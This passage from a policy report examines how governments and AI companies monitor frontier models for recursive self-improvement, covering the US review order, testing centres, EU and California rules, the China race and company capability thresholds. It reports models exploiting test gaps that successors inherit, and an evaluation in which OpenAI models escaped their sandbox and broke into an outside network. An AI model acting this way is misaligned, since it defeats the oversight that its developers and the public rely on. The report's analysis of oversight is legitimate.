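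The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The unknowns he lists include which models the framework covers, who has access to its text and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain, which has its own institute for testing frontier models.

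Some secrecy was inevitable because the order makes the benchmarking process classified, and publishing a list of the cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train for them. These reasons don't obviously apply to the framework, which is an arrangement between the government and private companies. Nothing in section 3 requires the administration to keep the framework's terms secret. When the order appeared, the think tank IAPS pointed out that it didn't specify which factors would decide coverage or how many of them would be made public.

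### Is self-improvement a ground for review?

The text of the order does not make recursive self-improvement a criterion for review. The threshold for a covered frontier model is based on cyber capability, and the Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way. The tests and the pass mark are classified, but the order specifies that they concern cyber capability. A model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

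Hacking ability and AI research ability often go together. Mythos Preview was strong at both, probably because both involve long stretches of writing, running and correcting code. The cyber threshold may catch many of the models that would matter for self-improvement, but it is an unreliable substitute for a test of research ability. A company could train a model specifically for AI research, or remove its knowledge of hacking, and the model could then stay below the threshold while doing more and more of the company's research.

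The order also doesn't specify what the government may test once it has access to a covered model. A model might come in for review because of its cyber skills, and reviewers might then test its AI research ability as well. However, access is subject to requirements on "use" and nondisclosure, and to protections for the developer's intellectual property, which the framework presumably spells out. Depending on the framework's terms, tests of AI research ability could be routine, optional or forbidden.

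Official statements do little to clarify what the reviews look for. In November the White House replied to questions from the Associated Press about the government's testing centre by saying that Trump had commissioned his council of science and technology advisers to report on risks and would ensure continued US leadership. It didn't answer the specific questions about the centre (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

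Congress hasn't filled the gap either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December, as the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

### Voluntary, or licensing in practice?

The more the order binds the government, the more its wording matters. If officials can delay any release they like, they could delay one because of the model's research ability without amending the order.

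The law supports reading the order's framework as voluntary, as the order describes it. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a permit system. It says such a system would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt to create one without that authority. BGR also finds no new mandatory regulation in the order and considers the voluntary framework a workable starting point, though it expects some people to object to the 30-day window.

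Organisations that seldom agree on regulation support the opposing view. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalled an earlier argument that the supposedly voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval, and presented the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the president decide which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

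OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI gave up a planned launch at the government's request and then waited for approval, although the order allowed it to refuse. Conner argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

Just Security mostly discusses what the government may lawfully compel, while the critics focus on what a company can refuse in practice. The critics have the better case on the practical question, although their evidence is mainly two episodes within a month, and the government later withdrew the controls in one of them. The threat behind the system is export controls, which rest on separate legal authority, so companies would have reason to fear them even if Trump had never signed the order.

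The motive for the controls is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were already in court. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction reflects a model's abilities or the government's relations with its developer. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's.

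Informal power of this kind would do little to limit self-improvement. The government can ask a company to postpone a launch, as it did with GPT-5.6, but the company can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime. Officials also can't object to a model speeding up research unless they know about it, and the order doesn't set up a way to tell them.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

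The most natural place in the US government to test models' ability to do AI research is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before taking its current name. The order gives it no role by name. Section 3 only has the lead agencies consult the Commerce Department, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre.

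The centre has tested this ability before. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That November, it and its British counterpart published the results of testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyber capability, and software and AI development. In some of them, Claude had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model.

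Those tests show that AI research ability could fall within the centre's work, but not that its current agreements with companies cover it. A June 2026 proposal from OpenAI suggests that the centre's work in this area was still incomplete. According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted the government to strengthen CAISI as its premier institution for evaluating frontier models and "measuring recursive self-improvement". OpenAI's document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), raises the subject in the same passage as cyber offence and biological misuse.

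Since then the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. If it tested a model's research ability today, the public might not learn the result.

It is also short of money and leadership. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director arrived in April 2026 and lost the job within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since then.

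Control of the centre seems to be moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. Cairncross's office also has a say in the NSA's designation of covered frontier models, so the move could bring the centre closer to the reviews.

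Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November, according to ABC News, describing a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right, since a centre with more money and access might still be unable to publish its findings.

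On 29 September Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’* (2026) explains that it directs the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's new name is therefore no evidence that it now tests for superintelligence, or for the process that might lead to it.

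### The Super Intelligence Force

The name of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, reflects the same change of vocabulary. Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

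The Force took on promises that companies had made a few days earlier. After a meeting with Trump in late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four points and centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US will stick to self-regulation. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the results.

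In December the Force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits.

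None of these deadlines specifically concerns self-improvement. Still, an auditor working with a company's own records might notice it sooner than a government tester who receives a model a month before release. The records could show how much research the company delegates to its models and whether people still check the results. But the companies are hiring the auditors and writing the first standards themselves, so an auditor may have no mandate to ask about self-improvement.

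### Britain, the European Union and California

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access or block a release. It took part in the 2024 tests of AI development skills, but its interest extends beyond the weeks before a launch. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The institute can therefore examine self-improvement if companies cooperate, but neither side has a duty to act on the findings.

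The EU has gone further than any other government in addressing self-improvement in a public text. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Every company that follows the code's safety chapter must assess the risk of losing human control, among other risks. The code names self-improvement, and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI, as possible sources of that risk. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks.

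This makes self-improvement a ground for assessment in Europe, though not for an American-style national security review. The company carries out the assessment and reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding requirements. The Act's duties centre on models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear whether they would cover a model that a US company kept entirely for its own research.

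California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

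These duties apply when a company is using a model internally but nobody outside has access to it, a stage the federal order largely misses. They don't cover research acceleration as such. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its possible consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company whose models had doubled the pace of its research would have to report this only if its risk assessment linked the speedup to such an outcome.

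California is still working out how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. How much the state learns about self-improvement will depend largely on how detailed the summaries have to be. A short statement that internal risks are low would give the state very little information, but a description of which research tasks the models perform and who reviews their work would include details that the federal order doesn't request.

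## Why do officials treat self-improvement as a national security matter?

The officials and members of Congress who want the government to watch for self-improvement have different fears. Some fear that China will achieve it first. Others fear that nobody could control the resulting AI, that new dangers would appear before agencies were ready, or that whoever owned or stole the model would gain too much power. These fears call for different policies, because a race with China is a reason to speed up and the prospect of losing control is a reason to slow down.

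### The race with China

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to the administration about AI self-improvement several times in 2026. His letter of 3 March was to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, whose department Congress had told to form a committee on advanced AI. In the letter, which appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, he suggested questions for the committee. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that capabilities would grow rapidly, a process he also called "recursive improvement", and whether that could give one side an enduring lead. He also asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for it, and how the US would know if they were close.

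Ten weeks later, Banks was more definite in a 13 May letter to five senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he compared AI to atomic weapons and argued that America might have to reach certain thresholds before its adversaries. The threshold he called "potentially the most meaningful" was AI that outperforms people at making AI breakthroughs and developing more powerful systems. Because such AI could improve rapidly and reinforce its own progress, he wrote, "America must reach this threshold before the PRC".

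Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, make a fuller version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that many AI systems carry out with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, which would be equivalent to a million people. To allow for large bottlenecks, they assume that progress might become only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

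The first country to achieve recursive self-improvement might develop weapons its rivals couldn't counter. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the examples of a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. In the extreme case, one state would have a "strategic monopoly" and could do as it liked with the others.

Critics can reply that a lead in AI research matters only if the gains compound. An example shows how far this is true. Suppose one country follows the same path as another but six months behind, and software efficiency doubles every six months. The leader's software is then twice as efficient. If progress speeds up to a doubling every month, after six months the leader's software is 64 times as efficient as the follower's. But if the leader then returns to its old pace while the follower speeds up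 in the same way, the gap shrinks back to twofold.

A lead that keeps growing requires compounding, but a temporary lead could still matter if the leader used it to do something the follower couldn't undo, such as disabling the follower's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a recursion could outpace rivals even if it never became explosive. The argument is weakest in moving from better software to military dominance. Sensors and missile defences take years to build and test, so a country that is 64 times ahead in software for half a year may gain little on the battlefield. Cyberweapons are the exception because they don't need factories.

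The literature on great-power competition does little to settle this question. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes that analysts have studied AI forecasts more rigorously than how very capable AI would affect US-China competition. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal accepts that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but adds that it "is not a given".

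### Losing control of successors

When people build an AI model, they choose its training data and write the tests it must pass. In recursive self-improvement, the previous model does much of this work. Suppose that model has learned to get high scores by exploiting gaps in its tests. If it writes the tests for its successor, they may contain the same gaps, and the successor could learn to exploit them too without anyone intending it. People would be less likely to notice because they would understand less about how the successor was built.

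Misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers didn't intend, is rare today. In its June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic warns that misalignment could build up from one generation of models to the next, becoming more common and harder to explain, and that people could eventually lose control. Gordon Goldstein quotes the passage in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).

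Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers couldn't rehearse the process safely. Engineers normally make a system reliable by testing it, watching it fail and fixing it, but a large-scale test of a recursion's later stages could itself be the disaster. They conclude that if people started a recursion at full speed with the best existing safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

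The risk of missing a serious flaw depends on the number of model generations as well as the quality of each check. If every new model had a 10% chance of carrying a serious flaw that reviewers missed, the chance of at least one over five generations would be 41%. People might have years to discover such a flaw at the current pace of development, but only months if models rapidly improved their successors.

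However, this calculation assumes that checking never improves. AI that is good at research could also be good at finding flaws in other AI, so each generation might be safer than the last. The outcome depends on whether checking improves as quickly as building does, and Anthropic lists solving alignment problems among the things it is least certain about. "Highly likely" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, though a much lower risk would be enough to concern a government.

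There is better evidence that developers sometimes fail to contain the models they already have. In a letter published in August by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators describe an internal OpenAI evaluation in July in which models escaped their testing environment and broke into another organisation's network, although nobody had told them to. The incident shows that a model can cause harm outside a company during testing, before any release, though it doesn't show a flaw passing from one model to the next.

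Unlike the hope of a lasting lead, the fear of losing control doesn't depend on compounding. People could lose control if AI does most of the research while they check less and less of it. Some commentary implies that the concern rests entirely on extreme speed. Goldstein, for instance, predicts that AI innovation will take "literally seconds" instead of months, though a large training run alone can take three months. He also writes that Claude can run its own operating code 52 times faster than before, but the figure comes from Anthropic's exercise in speeding up a small training program. Officials who rely on accounts like this could dismiss the whole concern once they learn that the details are wrong.

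### Too little time to react

On the same day as Banks's May letter, 35 members of the House from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Representative Latta's office (2026) published the letter, which is mostly about the large number of software vulnerabilities that models like Mythos Preview can find. But the members also warn that general-purpose models may gain new abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, and in AI research itself, "before federal agencies and infrastructure owners have time to adjust".

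They asked Cairncross to set up a process for spotting sudden jumps in capability. The process would identify when models reach new thresholds in cyber exploitation, help with weapons of mass destruction, or AI research and development. Under AI research and development, they mentioned the development of successor models, which could "materially shorten" the time government and industry have to respond. They also wanted timely briefings for Congress when new capabilities affect national security.

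Faster research would make government deadlines less useful. The review order allows 30 days for early access. If a company's progress became ten times as fast, it would advance as far in those 30 days as it now does in ten months. By the end of the review, the model officials had tested could be well behind the one the company was using.

The members point out that the case for monitoring doesn't depend on a particular forecast, because agencies need to recognise important capabilities when they appear, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Mythos Preview supports their point. When Anthropic announced the model in April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and regulators began examining the threat to banks only afterwards.

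Yet Mythos Preview caused this surprise without recursive self-improvement, since people still directed its development. The episode is therefore a reason to monitor AI capabilities in general. Self-improvement would make surprises more frequent, more so in some fields than others. A model that improves its successor's coding will probably improve its hacking too, because the skills overlap. Biological weapons also require laboratory work, which would slow progress in that field. Agencies would have the least warning about cyber capabilities, which they already test.

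### Theft and concentrated power

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gets a research workforce. The House members make this connection when they warn that successor development "could magnify model-weight security risks".

Companies already have trouble protecting their models. According to the House letter, unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. This gave them access to the model but not its weights. The letter also cites a White House memorandum about foreign groups, mainly in China, that train their own models on the answers of American models on an industrial scale, a practice called distillation. In late April, Senator Banks and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage, according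 to Banks's office in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Banks raised theft again in his August letter on unreleased models.

Stealing a model wouldn't make the thief equal to its owner, because running many copies takes many chips. But on the estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support 20 million AI researchers, a thief with a tenth as much could run about 2 million, still far more researchers than any AI company employs. The risk of theft therefore undermines the case for racing, because if the US reached Banks's threshold first with poor security, China might reach it days later.

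Good security doesn't remove the danger, because the lawful owner would have the same AI workforce. An AI company now depends on thousands of skilled people who can object to a plan, leak it or resign. If AI did their work, a few executives or officials could pursue a project that most of those people would have refused to join. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the state that ends up in control, and warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Outsiders would keep some leverage, because even an automated laboratory needs electricity and a steady supply of chips, but they could use that leverage only if they knew what the laboratory was doing.

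Stronger security can make it harder to catch a model's owner misusing it. Giving fewer people access makes the model harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice the misuse.

### Speed or restraint

In his May letter, Banks describes a "challenging dual mandate" to win the race with China while dealing with the security risks, and he acknowledges doubts about whether people can currently control powerful AI. He rejects a laissez-faire approach, heavy regulation that would give away America's lead, and arms-control agreements that he expects China to break.

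Banks proposes that, in talks, the US ask China to match any policy that would be in America's interest even if China cheated. Requiring companies to protect their model weights would easily qualify, since American models would be safer whatever China did. So would requiring companies to report when a model escapes from a test. Most of what Banks asks the administration to consider also qualifies, and would barely slow the companies down.

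If America paused research before AI reached the threshold and China cheated, China could get there first, so on Banks's view of the race a pause fails the test. But someone who thought recursive self-improvement would almost certainly escape control might accept a pause anyway, because winning such a race would be worthless. The result depends on how likely loss of control is, and Banks gives no estimate.

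RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government, published a strategy in 2026 meant to postpone the choice. Jack Clark of Anthropic summarises it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). RAND calls the strategy "Freedom of Action" and argues that too much is unknown to commit to one course. It says the US should spend money now on measures that would help in many futures, such as AI safety research, tools for seeing what AI projects at home and abroad can do, technology for verifying international agreements, and emergency plans.

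According to Clark, RAND compares seven strategies. In one, the US leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. In others, it develops superintelligence jointly with China or seeks a verified global halt. In the bleakest, prevention has failed and people cannot live alongside AI, so the US builds hardened, self-sustaining settlements to let some people keep control of their own lives.

RAND also identifies what would have to be true for each strategy to make sense:

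| What is uncertain | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to continue? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building it is more attractive | Restrain it or protect people from it |
| Can rivals agree on restraint? | Cooperation is possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may be sensible | Nobody can dictate terms |
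| Can technology controls stop AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Some projects will continue regardless |

This is more useful to officials than a general call for balance because it specifies which facts would change the policy. But keeping options open only works if there is time to use them. If recursive self-improvement began inside a company without officials knowing, they could miss the chance to choose a halt or a joint project. The strategy therefore depends heavily on the government's ability to see what AI companies are doing. Clark thinks current US policy is closest to the seventh strategy, acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes.

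Two other RAND papers propose goals meant to avoid the choice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying either to win the race or to limit its pace. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, caution helps a country compete, because handling accidents well gives it an advantage over countries that don't. This works best if AI advances steadily. In a race that one side could win within a year, better risk management would have little time to help.

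Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter countries from racing to build self-improving AI. They argue that a country in this race threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it either gains overwhelming power or loses control of its AI. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. They might begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it. Since every country would expect this response, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

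*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to accept inspections, so it doesn't predict a permanent standoff. Inspections could show that a data centre was running ordinary services and not building a more dangerous model. The paper also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. It rejects a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence as well, because China would see it and respond.

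MAIM gives more weight to loss of control than Banks's approach does, but it is hard to put into practice. A rival can see a missile silo from a satellite, but a recursion could start in an existing data centre when a company lets its models run more of their own experiments. The rival would have to judge from stolen messages or intercepted data whether people were still in charge. If it judged wrongly, it could attack an ordinary research project.

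Deterrence through sabotage also conflicts with the need to prevent theft. The threat of sabotage is credible only if foreign spies can get into AI companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get them into most of these companies. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to secure their model weights against terrorists and rogue states, and much of the same security would keep out China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". The paper still regards deterrence as worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appeared imminent, but argues that it would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. *Promoting Stability on the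 Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

### Banks's request to the reviewers

On 5 June, three days after Trump signed the review order, Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported on another letter from Banks to the administration. Banks supported the order and saw it as a blueprint for handling security risks beyond cyber. He asked the government to consider the risk that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention, and to account for it in any voluntary testing of the most advanced models.

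In his May letter, he had asked how the government could gain the insight to assess models for automated AI research. He now went further and asked for a particular testing programme to include self-improvement. The administration has kept the resulting framework secret, so the public can't tell from its terms whether his request had any effect.

The phrase "without human intervention" could also make the request narrower than Banks's own concerns. A model might do nearly all of a company's research while people still approved each major decision. That could already be enough to give America the lead he wants, or to give China a reason to steal the model. If reviewers waited until people were completely uninvolved, they would start their review after most of the danger had arrived.

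### Secrecy, profit and nearer threats

Treating self-improvement as a security matter affects who gets to decide about it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the term "securitisation" for what happens when officials present an issue as an existential threat. A small group then makes the decisions, with less debate and disclosure than people expect in ordinary politics. RUSI accepts that advanced AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects to access on terms that nobody outside can see.

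Members of both parties have raised similar concerns. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios about reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August five Senate Democrats complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's national security risk (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Secrecy is especially harmful here because experts disagree so much about whether a runaway is possible. If officials decided in secret that one was near, the researchers best able to find a mistake in their reasoning could not check it.

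The government doesn't need this much secrecy to examine models. RUSI points out that a published law lets the EU's AI Office require access to a model and bring in independent experts. A government could likewise publish what counts as a warning sign of self-improvement, while keeping a company's code and detailed test results confidential.

Security reviews may also favour the companies that are already ahead. RUSI argues that a company that gives the US government early access can gain an advantage in winning contracts and a barrier against competitors. But the relationship also gives officials power over the company, particularly if each company negotiates alone. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help companies resist political pressure and help new competitors find out what they have to do. Segal worries that if the government oversteps in its dealings with the companies, it will slow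 innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology.

A company that warns that its next model could transform the balance of power is also telling investors that the model will be very valuable, so its motives can be unclear. RUSI traces this ambiguity to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because of the risk of disinformation, and finds that market rhetoric and genuine concern have long coexisted inside AI companies.

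Anthropic has asked for rules that could cost it money. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing after Trump signed the order. Under his proposal, governments could block high-risk deployments because of cyber capability, biological weapons, loss of control or autonomous self-improvement. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it isn't conclusive, since a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Some of those who give the warning, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, aren't selling frontier models. Officials can also largely avoid having to judge sincerity by asking for evidence they can check, such as records of which research tasks AI completes.

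The most practical objection is that reviewers should concentrate on cyber and biological misuse, which are nearer and easier to test. For example, testers can see whether a model breaks into a test system. In the House letter, members say that officials assessing cyber capability should measure which types of vulnerability a model can reliably find or exploit, what each useful result costs, and how well the safeguards prevent misuse. They list no measures for AI research. Even in cyber defence, RUSI worries that too much attention to frontier models could distract from basic precautions such as protection against phishing.

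This is a good reason to put cyber tests first when the testers have little money, but a weak one to leave out tests of AI research. A hacking test can only measure the danger of the model under review. If that model is also speeding up work on its successor, the test result will go out of date sooner, and the reviewer needs to know how soon.

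## Where have companies and institutes drawn the line?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds describe a job that a model can take over, and others describe how much faster AI progress becomes. A government could adopt one of these as its own warning sign, but it would have to choose which kind to use. The choice matters because a model could double the pace of progress while every researcher keeps their job, or replace a whole team and barely change the pace if the work was mostly waiting for chips.

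### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The other is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and the company keeps up that pace for several months.

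The speed test has a clear number and baseline, but OpenAI can apply it only after the fact. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made progress that takes 15 months at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had crossed the line. The agent test could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI hasn't defined it well. AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay from May 2026, asks what would distinguish a superhuman research scientist from these existing systems.

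When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with stronger security and can't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. The requirements for Critical also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends measures, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

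The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had four levels and treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy. The 2025 revision removed the low and medium levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

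OpenAI was still using the 2025 levels on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. The designation was for cyber capability, so by then OpenAI had placed no model at Critical for self-improvement. The "automated research intern" it says it has built sounds closer to High, although an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer.

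### Anthropic's doubling of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) sets its threshold for AI research at the point where AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers of version 3.0, published in February 2026, pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. The next two updates did not change the substance of the threshold.

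The choice matters because extra research labour usually raises the pace less than proportionally. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier growth example, researchers would have to become about 3.2 times as productive to double the pace. Anthropic therefore chose the more demanding reading, and its staff could become three times as productive without crossing the line.

Before February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two thresholds for AI research and development. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to protect the model's weights and make an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had dealt with them. The higher one, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which combines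 growth in computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic estimated in the policy that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. If two years of growth at that rate took place in one year, effective compute would increase more than a thousandfold.

Version 3 kept the threshold of two years' progress in one but applied it to capabilities, and dropped the separate threshold based on an entry-level researcher. Under this version, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports that cover all its deployed models. The company still makes the judgement. Since late April, however, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer.

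On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the old AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling the threshold out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The new threshold may be just as close. Salvaggio describes a November 2026 assessment by METR, done at Anthropic's request. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. By those estimates, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly short of the threshold.

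That result is too uncertain to settle the matter. METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, while the policy uses the average for 2018 to 2024, and a different baseline could move the result across the policy's threshold. Anthropic also withheld the most useful evidence from publication, saying it might help competitors. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) adds in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate. Anthropic's safety policy gives it the opposite incentive, since a lower estimate keeps it below its own threshold.

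### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, distinguishes speeding up AI research from replacing the people who do it more clearly than OpenAI's framework does. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than "historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. The cost condition excludes a model that needs so much computing power to do a team's work that it would cost far more than the team.

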